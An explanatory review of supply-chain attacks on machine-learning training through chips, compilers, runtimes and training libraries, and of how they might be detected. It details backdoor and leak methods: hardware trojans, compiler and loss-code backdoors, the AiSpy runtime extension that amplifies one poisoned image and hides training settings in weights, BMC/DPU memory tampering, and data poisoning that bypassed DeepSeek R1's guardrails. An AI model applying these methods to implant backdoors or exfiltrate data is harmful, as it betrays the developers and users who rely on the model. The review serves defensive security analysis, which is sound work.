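# Supply-Chain Attacks on Machine Learning Training Through Hardware and Toolchains, and How They Can Be Detected

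## How a model is trained and who supplies the machinery

A supply-chain attack on machine learning reaches a model through something its developer got from someone else. A company that trains a large model makes only a small part of what the training depends on. It buys or rents the chips, downloads most of the software, and relies on compilers, random number generators and memory made by other firms. A malicious supplier of any of these could change what the model learns, change how the finished model behaves on one machine, or pass the developer's secrets to an outsider. Researchers have built working examples of each kind of attack in the laboratory. Customers and auditors can check for these attacks, but each check covers only some of the machinery.

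### One training step

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by repeating one short procedure many times.

The procedure starts with a batch, a small random sample of the training data. The network computes an output for every example in the batch, and a loss function scores each output against the right answer: the worse the output, the higher the loss. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus worked from the network's last layer back to its first, then yields the gradient, the vector of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. Finally the weights move a short way against the gradient, so that the loss on those examples should fall a little. This is stochastic gradient descent, and *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a review of the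 mathematics, gives its rule for small batches as

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{\alpha_k}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k} \nabla f_i(w_k)$$

Here $w_k$ and $w_{k+1}$ are the lists of all the weights before and after step $k$. $S_k$ is the batch, $|S_k|$ is the number of examples in it, and $i$ runs over those examples. $f_i(w_k)$ is the loss on example $i$ under the current weights, and $\nabla f_i(w_k)$ is its gradient. The learning rate $\alpha_k$ is a small positive number that scales the step. Suppose one weight is 0.80, the batch holds two examples whose gradients for that weight are 2 and 4, and the learning rate is 0.01. The average gradient is 3, so the new weight is 0.80 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.77.

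To apply the rule, a random number generator picks $S_k$, a chip computes the gradients, and memory holds the weights between steps. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* points out that the path of the weights depends on which examples are randomly drawn at each step, as well as on the data, the starting weights and the learning rates. Whoever controls the random numbers therefore has some influence over the result, even without altering any training examples.

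*Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) describes small-batch descent as the mainstream method, but developers of large models now use more elaborate ways of updating the weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained most of its model with a method called Muon, and the rest, including the layers that take in text and output predictions, with the older AdamW. Muon keeps a running total of past gradients, in which each gradient's contribution shrinks by a constant factor at every step, and reshapes that total before subtracting it from the weights. This matters for security because a wrong gradient stays in the total and keeps affecting the weights for some steps after the fault that caused it has gone.

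### From the training script to the chip

The training rule fits on one line, but applying it to a large model takes many layers of software and hardware, and hardly any developer makes all of them.

The developer's own engineers write the training script, the top layer of the software. It sets the data, the learning rate and the shape of the network, and leaves the rest to a framework, usually PyTorch, originally developed at Meta, or Google's JAX. Runs that span many chips need further libraries. *InfraRSI* (2026), a paper on training infrastructure, cites two public ones: TorchTitan, made for PyTorch, and Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The framework breaks the script into elementary operations such as matrix multiplications and sums. DeepSeek's engineers estimate that their V4 design would have required hundreds of separate PyTorch operations.

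A runtime executes those operations by putting them in order, allocating memory for them and sending them to the hardware. PyTorch contains one, and others include Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and Nvidia's TensorRT. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain in *(A)iSpy* that these programs accept third-party modules because no runtime can ship with support for every make of chip. Hardware vendors and others therefore plug in their own code. That code works directly on the memory that holds the numbers, because copying them to a safe place first would slow it down too much. How much a module can access varies considerably between runtimes.

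A compiler translates the model from the framework into a program the chip can run. As *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes, the compiler usually represents the model as a graph of operations, rewrites the graph in a lower-level form that specifies memory use and parallelism, rewrites that in the language of a chip family, such as Nvidia's CUDA, and then produces machine code. Each rewrite also optimises the program, so even an uncompromised compiler's output looks little like its input. Some compilers are open-source projects, such as TVM, and others come from large firms, such as Google's XLA and Nvidia's NVCC. The toolchain consists of compilers, code generators and chip-design software.

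The arithmetic happens in kernels, short programs tuned to one kind of chip. Chip vendors publish many ready-made kernels, such as those in Nvidia's cuDNN and cuBLAS, as well as tools for writing new ones. *TileBench* (2026), a benchmark of such tools, cites Amazon's Neuron Kernel Interface alongside Nvidia's tools, and *CAKE* (2026) cites Triton, TileLang, Nvidia's cuTile and the PyTorch team's Helion.

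A developer with enough engineers can write its own kernels, as DeepSeek did when it replaced the vast majority of those PyTorch operations with kernels written in TileLang. It also replaced cuBLAS with its own DeepGEMM library, because cuBLAS could not guarantee bit-identical results for a piece of text regardless of its position in the batch. These changes made DeepSeek partly independent of its suppliers, but they changed the list of suppliers more than they shortened it. An outside community maintains TileLang, and DeepSeek built the Z3 theorem prover and a component of TVM into it. The engineers also matched TileLang's translation rules to those of Nvidia's compiler so that both would give identical results.

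The driver and the firmware sit below the kernels. The driver is a program on the host computer that hands work to the chip, and the firmware is code that runs inside the device. The chip's vendor normally writes both, and customers can rarely read the firmware's source. The accelerator is a chip built to speed up neural network arithmetic, such as a GPU, one of Google's TPUs, or an FPGA, whose circuit the buyer configures. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei all design accelerators. A developer who switches from one company's accelerator to another's also changes most of the software beneath the framework. For example, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an account of getting a DeepSeek model to run correctly on an AMD chip, refers to AMD's own instruction manual and kernel libraries.

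A large model's weights do not fit on the accelerator chip, so they are stored in separate memory chips, mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, and moved back and forth as the computation needs them. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) note in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of accelerator security, that some secure GPU designs treat memory as trustworthy if it shares a package with the processor, since an intruder can no longer tap the wires between the two. Sharing a package does not protect against a manufacturer that tampers with the memory it makes.

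The accelerator also has a supply chain. The firm whose name is on the chip designs it, but often licenses some of the circuit blocks (IP cores) from specialist vendors. Its engineers use software from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence to turn the design into a description of individual logic gates, then send that description to a foundry, commonly TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chip. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) name four parties who could secretly add malicious logic: the designer, the vendor of a licensed block, anyone who intercepts the design files in transit, and the manufacturer. Their list omits the makers of the design software, even though that software generates the gate-level description. The researchers write that one of the four acting alone is often enough, and they doubt that anyone can verify that a finished chip with billions of transistors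 provides exactly the logic its design specifies.

Earlier accounts of the threat were less detailed. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) considered four actors: the cloud platform, the provider of data and baseline models, the hardware manufacturer and the user. It did not include the makers of compilers or libraries. In 2022, Clifford and colleagues marked 24 places between the raw data and the running model where an attacker could insert something. Their diagram includes compilation of the finished model but, as they acknowledge, omits the compilation done for training.

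### Backdoors, triggers and trojans

The idea that a supplier could hide something in a working model goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who cannot afford weeks of computing on many GPUs and pays someone else to train a network. The customer sends the trainer the network's design and receives the weights. Because the customer does not fully trust the trainer, the customer accepts the network only if its accuracy on held-out examples meets a target. A dishonest trainer can pass this test with a network that performs well on ordinary inputs and goes wrong only on inputs with a feature the trainer chose.

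In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, the network classified American street signs. It mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a special sticker on it, and a yellow Post-it note worked as the sticker. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. To explain why this is possible, Gu and colleagues describe one network that reads signs, another that looks only for the sticker, and a final layer that lets the sticker detector overrule the sign reader. The trainer cannot deliver that arrangement because the customer has fixed the design, but malicious training can build the detector into the weights of the network the customer ordered. The customer's test misses it because none of the held-out examples have stickers.

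Security researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor. It appears only under a condition chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In the street-sign case the trigger is the sticker, but in other attacks it may be a time or an event. The payload is what the modification does when triggered, which here is to produce the wrong label. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, without any trigger. *BadNets* showed that high clean accuracy is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

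Hardware engineers had used some of the same vocabulary for circuits. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, made during design or manufacture. According to Lee and colleagues, it generally has a trigger that a rare event activates, so the circuit passes ordinary functional tests after fabrication, and a payload that may falsify results, leak information or drain the battery. A hardware trojan and a model backdoor can occur together or separately. A trojan that drains the battery does not affect what a model learned, and the *BadNets* trainer did not need an unusual chip to insert a backdoor.

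### Changes in the weights, changes in execution, and leaks

Some tampering ends up in the weights. The standard case is the *BadNets* street-sign network, whose backdoor remains when the weights are copied to clean hardware running clean software. Such a backdoor may also survive further training. When Gu and colleagues retrained their American network to read Swedish signs, it still lost 25% of its accuracy on average when the trigger was in view. Random faults are less durable because a training run keeps correcting the weights and, as Lee and colleagues observe, can often recover from a corrupted bit. To look for tampering in the weights, an auditor would have to examine both the weights and the record of the run that produced them, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers alone whether they have been tampered with.

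Other tampering exists only while the compromised chip or compiled program is in use. Warnecke and colleagues modified an accelerator so that it swapped 30 of a traffic-sign model's weights, 0.069% of them, as they streamed in. The file on disk never changed, so it passes a cryptographic check, and the model behaves normally on any other chip. Clifford and colleagues got a comparable result with a compiler, a possibility that Ken Thompson had raised for ordinary software in 1984. An auditor can't detect this kind of tampering by inspecting the stored weights, and would need to examine the chip or the compiled program that runs.

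An attack may leak the training data, the weights, or the settings of the run without changing the model's behaviour. A hardware trojan can serve as the channel, and Rahaman and colleagues showed that a compromised runtime can send information out in the released weights or in the model's answers. Accuracy tests do not measure leakage, so an auditor would have to examine everything that leaves the machine, including the published model, and the component that had access to the leaked information.

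Tampering with the same component may or may not change a model's weights. A chip that miscalculates during training can alter them, but the same error after training does not. A malicious compiler can likewise plant a backdoor in the weights or add one that is independent of them. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some backdoors can be found reliably only at the stage where the attacker inserted them, so inspecting only the finished model is not enough to rule out backdoors. There may also be more than one file of weights to inspect, because developers commonly round a trained model to fewer bits before deployment. Clifford and colleagues cite work by Ma and others on a backdoor that is inactive at full precision and becomes active after rounding. An auditor who received only the original file would have no active backdoor to find.

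## Who the attacker is and what the attacker is assumed to control

Every laboratory attack on the hardware or toolchains used in training assumes a threat model, which states what the attacker can access, knows and wants. The danger an attack poses depends on who could deliver it as well as how well it works. A clumsy attack may be serious if anyone with an account on a software repository could deliver it, while a trojan that works perfectly is no danger to a customer whose suppliers had no chance to insert it.

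The table below compares seven attackers. The entries on chip makers and chip tools draw mainly on Warnecke and colleagues and on *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025). *HAMLOCK* describes an attack divided between an altered model and an altered chip. The entry on runtime extensions follows Rahaman and colleagues, the compiler entry follows Clifford and colleagues, and the last row describes the arrangement in *BadNets*. "Later contact" means that someone must reach the victim's machine or data again after the insertion. It does not include showing the finished system a trigger.

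| Attacker | Access | Knowledge of the victim's model and data | Moment of insertion | Later contact needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator designer | The whole circuit design | Normally none, because the model does not exist yet | During design | For a targeted backdoor, someone must copy the model and load the changes into the chip |
| Supplier of a licensed circuit block | One block, which may be the accelerator itself | Normally none | Before the block joins the larger chip | As for the designer |
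| Foundry | The gate-level description or the layout | None for a stock chip; the full weights and a few clean inputs if the customer orders a chip for a finished model | Just before or during manufacture | As for the designer with a stock chip; none if the foundry has the model |
| Provider of chip-design or code-generation tools | Whatever the tool produces, such as the file that configures an FPGA | None for a stock chip; for an FPGA, where the model's weights will sit in memory | When an engineer runs the tool | As for the designer with a stock chip; none for an FPGA configured around a known model |
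| Compiler author | The compiled program | None in advance; the structure of each model as it passes through, but no training data | Compilation | None |
| Publisher of a runtime extension | Varies by runtime; at its widest, the gradients and weights just before each update | None in advance; once installed, the network's structure and each passing batch, but never the whole dataset | Installation | None for sabotage; a partner outside for the main backdoor and leak attacks |
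| Outsourced training provider | The entire training run | The network's design and the training data, but not the customer's held-out test examples | Training | None |

Chip makers act earliest and know the least about the model, while software suppliers act later, when their code can read the model directly. The rows can overlap because one company, such as Nvidia, may occupy several of them. Someone inside such a company who put a trojan in the chip could reach it through routine driver updates for years afterwards, a channel that a foundry lacks.

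### The chip comes before the model

The designer's main difficulty is that the chip usually goes into production before the victim's model is trained. Warnecke and colleagues point out that companies design accelerators such as Google's TPU without reference to the particular models they will run. The chip's maker and the model's owner are also often different firms. To plant a targeted backdoor, such as one that makes a network misread stop signs, the attacker has to know which weights to change and what values to give them, but a designer working years ahead doesn't have those weights.

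The finished chip cannot identify the model either, because it receives the weights in portions and has no record of which layer or network each portion belongs to. Many earlier hardware trojans avoided this problem because they were designed for models the manufacturer already knew. Those trojans also work poorly when the owner updates the model.

Warnecke and colleagues describe a hardware trojan that leaves the factory inactive, with circuitry for swapping weights and an interface for receiving the new values. After deployment, the attacker obtains a copy of the model, works out a small set of weight changes and loads them. The attacker needs no training data. In their example of a self-driving car, the attacker could do this during a routine inspection, by breaking in, over a remote connection, or by infiltrating the company that deploys the model. Different people could carry out the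 two stages without knowing much about each other's work, and an attacker could put the trojan in every car but activate it in only a few.

This approach requires a second intrusion on top of the one in the supply chain. It also suits a finished model much better than one in training. The trojan finds its targets by comparing incoming data with a stored list, and training changes the weights at every step, so a list made from one copy of the weights would probably soon stop matching.

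Other attackers get help from someone who supplies the weights or the data. In the scenario Amgain and colleagues describe in *HAMLOCK*, the chip is built after the model is trained. A customer either downloads an altered model from a public repository or trains a clean model, then sends it to a dishonest manufacturer to build into a device. The manufacturer therefore has the weights before it finalises the trojan. It also has a handful of clean inputs, which a hardware vendor could reasonably request for checking performance. This is plausible for small devices with custom chips, but *HAMLOCK* excludes commercial GPUs. A company that buys stock GPUs for a data centre does not hand over its weights before the chips exist, so the paper is weak evidence about that company's exposure.

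A software supplier can solve the same problem by working with a partner who supplies data. In *(A)iSpy*, the publisher of a runtime extension agrees on a secret mark with an outside partner, who places marked examples where the victim will collect training data. The extension then only needs to recognise the mark, whatever model the victim trains. The attack fails if the victim doesn't install the extension or doesn't collect the marked examples.

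An attacker who doesn't know the model can instead choose an effect that works on any model. Warnecke and colleagues cite an attack by Liu and others that injects glitches into an accelerator to make it misclassify inputs, without the attacker choosing which wrong answer it gives. They also cite a trojan that responds to a manipulated input by bypassing the accelerator, so the weights hardly matter. During training, a chip that sometimes miscalculates could disturb any network, as could a random number generator that a supplier has rigged. Attacks this general usually give the attacker less control. Random errors may make a model worse, but an attacker who knows nothing about the model can't easily use them to teach it one chosen mistake.

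### What each goal requires

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with advanced models, divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Leaks fall outside both categories because they breach confidentiality rather than integrity.

A targeted backdoor, which is a form of subversion, requires the most assumptions. The attacker needs knowledge of the model, a partner, or a position from which to read the model in transit. A backdoor in the weights also has to survive any further training, and one in a chip or compiled program works only while the victim keeps using that chip or program. Someone usually also has to present the trigger to the finished system, although a hardware trojan can wait for a condition that arises on its own. Amgain and colleagues give the example of a trojan in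 a military system that activates only after months of operation.

Banerjee and Aarne also describe a more ambitious attack, in which a model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without any trigger. They judge that current models lack the situational awareness and agency for this. None of the hardware attacks described here has a similar effect. Swapping a few weights can change a model's answer to an input that contains a trigger, but it is hard to see how a chip designer could specify a lasting loyalty in advance.

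An attack that only degrades training requires the fewest assumptions about the attacker. The attacker has to cause enough errors, but doesn't need the weights, the data, a partner or later contact. Rahaman and colleagues' extension can sabotage training by itself, although it does so more precisely when it monitors the gradients. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to notice through performance monitoring and capability benchmarks. Their view is convincing if the damage is large or the developer can forecast the model's scores well. When a company trains a new design at a new scale, a slightly disappointing result could have many innocent causes.

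They also doubt that states would bother with sabotage at present, since they see no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI and no weapons programmes that depend on AI yet. They expect this to change. In October 2026, a CNN story republished by Scripps News said the two countries' race for AI supremacy had intensified, so the first reason may already be weaker.

To leak information, the attacker needs access to something valuable and a way to get it out. A runtime extension routinely has access to the training settings. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that finding a competitive set for LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, can take up to 20 days of GPU computing, so the settings are worth money. Their extension opens no network connection, because ordinary monitoring might catch it, and relies on a partner who can inspect the released weights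 or query the finished model. This method fails if the developer releases neither the weights nor access to the model.

An attacker who wants training know-how may have easier options than compromising a company's runtime, such as bribing an employee or reading internal chat. According to a RAND report on protecting what it calls algorithmic insights, this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes it far harder to contain than a file of weights.

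### Which assumptions are strong

The most ordinary assumption in the table is that a developer installs a stranger's package. In Rahaman and colleagues' scenario, the publisher gives a malicious package a name similar to a genuine package's, and it runs with the installing user's normal permissions. Attackers have already compromised real packages that AI developers use. The partner's role is also fairly modest, since large training sets include much material that anyone can post.

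Control of an accelerator's design or manufacture is a much stronger assumption. Warnecke and colleagues concede that their attacker needs significant capabilities, but argue that nation-states and multinational corporations have them. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs, but acknowledge that there are no known widespread incidents involving deep-learning accelerators. The small number of confirmed cases could mean that attacks are rare or that detection is poor.

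Technical skill is becoming less of a barrier for attackers. NYU Tandon's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* describes a finding by a group led by Ramesh Karri that systems such as ChatGPT can create hardware trojans. Jason Blocklove, the study's lead author, said that AI tools simplify the process. An attacker still has to get the trojan into another company's chip, so these tools help insiders much more than outsiders.

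Access to the victim's weights is a weak assumption for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but a strong one for a secret model whose owner sells access and guards the weights. The RAND report "Securing AI Model Weights," by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, covers the second case. It classifies attackers by their operational capacity and sets out five security levels. Protection against theft would also hinder an attacker who needs a copy of the model before arming a dormant trojan. It would do much less against a malicious compiler author or a chip that miscalculates, because neither attack requires stealing the weights.

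Banerjee and Aarne also complain that RAND's threat model and defensive framework for confidentiality have no equivalent for integrity. They find no map of the threats, no defined security levels and no concrete defensive guidance. Their own report begins to fill this gap. It lists nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as possible attackers, and considers poisoned data, rather than hardware, the primary route for all of them, with other routes a lower priority.

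There is good evidence for that ranking. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic researchers who found that 250 malicious documents could backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They also report that in 2025 one person, known as Pliny the Liberator, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and could then bypass the guardrails of its R1 model. An outsider would therefore have little reason to start with a chip factory. A supplier, or an insider at one, might choose differently because they already have the access to hardware that outsiders would struggle to get. Careful filtering of training data would also make routes other than data poisoning relatively more attractive.

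### Tampering after delivery

An intruder can also tamper with uncompromised equipment after the customer has installed it. On 29 October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, which presents research on this kind of attack. Garland (2026) says in the firm's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, that Nvidia partnered in the demonstration. Eclypsium sells protection for firmware and AI infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

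The attack goes through small computers that sit beside a server's main processor. A data processing unit (DPU) takes over networking, encryption and some security work. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when it is switched off. Some devices in a server have direct memory access, which means they can read and write its memory without going through the main processor. An attacker who controls such a device can change a model's weights in memory without changing the file on disk.

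*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), a CNN story as carried by Scripps News, reports that the attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to the DPU or the BMC, and that certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and modify code and data in the machine's memory. The researchers said the attack takes less than a minute and the model's user notices nothing.

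Eclypsium demonstrated the attack on an Nvidia computing platform and says that other makers' hardware could also be vulnerable. By changing weights remotely, the researchers greatly increased the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. CNN describes these as individual cases and gives no success rate, so they show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, also quotes a warning in the firm's report that a subtle change could push a model towards writing insecure code. Geller writes that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

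An Nvidia spokesperson welcomed the work with Eclypsium but told CNN that the company had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that how well such protections work depends on how customers configure and use them, which is compatible with Nvidia's position. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security researcher who reviewed the findings for CNN, considered the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. Eclypsium's contribution was to demonstrate what a known method can do to a model's answers.

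How much the conditions protect a customer depends on how often intruders can reach a BMC or a DPU. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and built nine working exploits. Cyber Security News reports that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a BMC flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw lets an attacker bypass authentication remotely. Access to a BMC therefore looks like a fairly ordinary assumption, at least where the customer patches slowly or leaves the management network exposed.

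There is less evidence on DPUs. Nvidia presents its BlueField DPUs as a separate security layer that keeps working even if an intruder takes over the host. In the conference talk *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael of Eclypsium start from the DPU instead. They bypass the secure startup check on a BlueField-3, install malicious code that loads when the DPU starts, and attack the host's memory from there. The talk shows that a device meant to guard a server can become a way in. It does not directly refute Nvidia's claim, because that claim concerns an intruder who begins on the host, and Nvidia's latest description covers the newer BlueField-4.

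Unlike someone who implants a circuit in a chip, an attacker who tampers this way does not have to anticipate a future model, because the weights are already in memory when the attacker gets in. The attacker also needs no help from a designer or a foundry. But the customer can do more to counter this tampering, by patching firmware, restricting the management network and turning on memory protection. None of those measures removes a malicious circuit, and a trojan inserted once in a widely sold chip could reach many customers.

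The cases CNN describes involve models answering questions. If an intruder changed only the copy of the weights in memory, reloading them from a clean file should undo the damage, provided the intruder no longer had access. The same access during a training run could have a more lasting effect, because the run might save the altered weights and continue from them, although later training steps might also gradually erase the change.

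## Malicious code inside training libraries and runtimes

Malicious code in a training library can change a model in memory without first breaking into the machine, as an outside intruder must, because training gives the library access to the weights and gradients. Researchers have hidden attacks in the code that computes the loss, in extensions to the runtime, and in the routine that sets a network's starting weights.

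### Loss code that never sees its results

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) considers an attacker whose only action is to insert malicious code into the part of a library that computes the loss. The paper calls the attack blind because the attacker knows roughly what the code is for, such as classifying photographs, but doesn't know the training data or the learning rate, and never sees the code run or the model it produces. This route was plausible at the time because the three most popular PyTorch repositories on GitHub had tests that checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

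Whenever the training script asks for the loss on a batch, the malicious code also makes altered copies of the examples, with the trigger added and the attacker's labels attached. It computes a second loss on these copies, which is low when the model gives the attacker's answer, and returns a weighted sum of the two:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{main}}$ is the normal training loss, $\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the loss on the altered copies, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ set how much each counts. The rest of the program is unchanged, including the optimiser, which moves the model's weights against the gradient of this sum. The model therefore learns both tasks.

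Choosing $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ is difficult because the two tasks conflict. For a photograph of a dog with the trigger on it, the correct output is "dog" under the main task and the attacker's label under the hidden one. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy falls and the customer may notice. The right balance depends on the data and the network. An attacker who controlled the training could try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker can't, so the code has to find the balance while it runs. It computes a separate gradient for each loss, then picks the positive weights, adding up to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. In general this gives less weight to the task with the larger gradient, so that neither task dominates the other.

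Automatic balancing helped less than the paper's text suggests. In a test with two backdoors in one model, accuracy on the main task was 94.5% with fixed equal weights and 96.0% with automatic balancing. The text claims an improvement of at least 3%, but the figures in the paper's table show about half that. Accuracy on the backdoors was 93% to 94% with equal weights and 95% with automatic balancing. Still, a blind attacker could not have known in advance that equal weights would be good enough.

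The main experiments used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The backdoor made the network label images containing a trigger as "hen". The trigger was either a nine-pixel pattern, a single pixel, or a toy placed in the scene, and each worked 99% of the time. Accuracy on images without a trigger fell by at most 0.4 percentage points.

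Other experiments gave the model a second function. A network that read two-digit numbers added the digits when it saw one trigger and multiplied them when it saw another, with about 95% accuracy on each. A network that counted the faces in a photograph switched to identifying four particular people when one pixel was off. This backdoor was the least reliable, with 62% accuracy compared with 4% for a clean model. A language model that rated film reviews learned to call reviews positive if they mentioned the director Ed Wood, and did so 98% of the time. The attacker wouldn't have to alter the input in that case, because other people write reviews that contain the name.

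Auditing the training data would not reveal any of these attacks, because the poisoned examples exist only in memory during the run. The extra computation slows training, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the delay by tampering with only a tenth of the batches. They also point out that a customer can't recognise a delay without knowing how long training should take on that machine. A careful reading of the source code would reveal the attack.

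They also propose an automatic check based on the computational graph, the framework's record of the operations that led from the input to the loss. The hidden task adds operations to this graph. An expert could approve and sign the correct graph, and the training program could compare its own graph with the signed one. It has to do this at every step, because an attack on only some steps can still succeed. The check assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code and cannot access the optimiser or the gradients on their way to it.

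### Code between the gradient and the update

AiSpy, a malicious runtime extension that Rahaman and colleagues described in July 2026, acts after backpropagation has produced the gradients and before the optimiser uses them. At each step it reads the values it can access, including the incoming batch, and overwrites some of them if its conditions for acting are met. This can happen even when the training script, the network's design and the compiler contain no malicious code. A check of the computational graph that produces the loss would probably miss a change to the gradients, because the change happens after backpropagation through that graph is complete.

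Unlike most earlier attacks through software, AiSpy can also react to events. It can wait for a particular image to appear or for training to be nearly finished, and it can measure the normal range of gradient sizes and keep its own changes within it.

Frameworks allow this kind of access for the sake of speed and to support many makes of chip. In ONNX Runtime, the modules that support Nvidia, Intel and AMD hardware all register through the same interfaces that AiSpy uses, so a developer can't simply switch those interfaces off. The reach of an extension depends on the runtime:

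- ONNX Runtime gives the widest access during training. It turns the gradients into named outputs of the training graph, and a registered module can read and change them before the update.
- PyTorch doesn't give a hardware extension an overall view of the gradients. Code running in the same process can reach them through hooks, which are documented functions that PyTorch calls at set points in the computation.
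- TensorRT runs finished models. A custom module there receives only the inputs of the operation it carries out, so it can change a model's answers but not its training.

Rahaman and colleagues built their working training attack in ONNX Runtime, whereas developers of large models mostly train in PyTorch or JAX. PyTorch's narrower interface probably offers little protection, because any package that the training script imports runs in the same process and could attach its own hooks.

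### One poisoned image

The attack with the most striking results uses the outside partner and the secret mark to turn a weak data-poisoning attack into a strong one. The partner's poisoned image carries both the mark, which is a faint noise-like pattern spread over the whole image, and an ordinary visible or near-invisible trigger that the finished model will respond to. Developers routinely crop and recolour training images, which damages individual pixels, but the extension can still recognise the mark because it adds up the evidence from all the pixels. In tests, it found 91% to 96% of marked images after such processing. A simpler mark, hidden in the last bit of each pixel value, survived less than 20% of the time.

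When the extension finds a marked image, it removes the mark so that the model learns the trigger rather than the mark. It then inserts the image into many later batches and enlarges its gradient while keeping it within the normal range. This makes the model train as if the dataset contained many bad images instead of one.

Rahaman and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They used two existing backdoor attacks, BadNets with a white square as the trigger and WaNet, which warps the image too slightly for a person to see. They ran each experiment three times, and the table gives average attack success rates with a single poisoned image in the training set.

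| Training set | BadNets alone | BadNets with AiSpy | WaNet alone | WaNet with AiSpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

The paper's text reports attack success rates over 97% on all three datasets, but its table supports that only for CIFAR-10. Even with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BadNets alone reached only 0.9%, compared with 98.0% with the extension. Results were similar on two larger networks, at 90% to 97% from one image. The version built into ONNX Runtime reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 2%.

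An independent replication would be useful for two reasons. First, the paper's explanation of the single-image case treats one image as 0.02% of the training set, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one image is 0.002%. The amplification it describes would then reach only a tenth of its stated target. This doesn't overturn the measured success rates, but it leaves them less well explained. Second, the ONNX Runtime results match the earlier Python results to the last digit because both versions started from the same trained networks and used the same random seed. The ONNX Runtime results therefore confirm that the attack works inside a real runtime, but they aren't a second measurement of how well it works.

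It is also unclear how much the method would help someone poison a language model. The mark is a small change to continuous values such as pixel brightness, which ordinary text does not have. The paper suggests extending the method to audio and similar data. Attackers may not need the method for language models anyway, since the Anthropic researchers succeeded with 250 documents.

### Leaking the settings and spoiling the run

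AiSpy's second main attack steals the training settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Rahaman and colleagues tried it on 19 combinations of language model and dataset, using five models with 82 million to 7 billion weights. The settings come from a known list of plausible values, so a 14-bit message is enough to identify them.

If the developer will publish the weights, the extension hides the message in them at the end of training. It spreads each bit over about a thousand weights in a pattern that only the partner can regenerate, and each weight changes very little. The partner recovered every bit in all 57 runs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 0.0024. The message survived further training and the removal of half the weights.

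If the developer plans to sell access to the model but keep the weights secret, the extension adds extra training at the end of the run. This teaches the model to answer a few odd but harmless-looking questions with particular English words that each stand for a setting. Nine questions were enough to recover all the settings. This version left more traces. The added material made up 5% to 15% of the text in the final phase, and perplexity rose by up to 10%. The hidden answers survived five further passes over clean data and began to fade after ten. A developer who knew exactly how many steps the run should have taken might notice the extra training.

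The stolen settings are probably less useful than the paper implies. On one dataset, the 7-billion-weight model reached a perplexity of 11 with the best settings and 385 with the "default" ones. But the defaults were picked at random from the list, and they made the model far worse than it was before the additional training, when its perplexity was 25. A competent competitor would choose better settings. All 19 cases also involved further training of existing models, so they don't show what the attack would do in the first, much longer training of a large model.

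The extension can also sabotage training without a partner. Late in training, when the true gradients have become small, it adds random noise to them, which leaves the model slightly less accurate than it should be. Rahaman and colleagues aimed for an accuracy drop of 1 to 3 percentage points, which they describe as within the natural variation between runs. Across nine combinations of image network and dataset, the measured drops ranged from 0.1 to 2.9 points and averaged 1.4.

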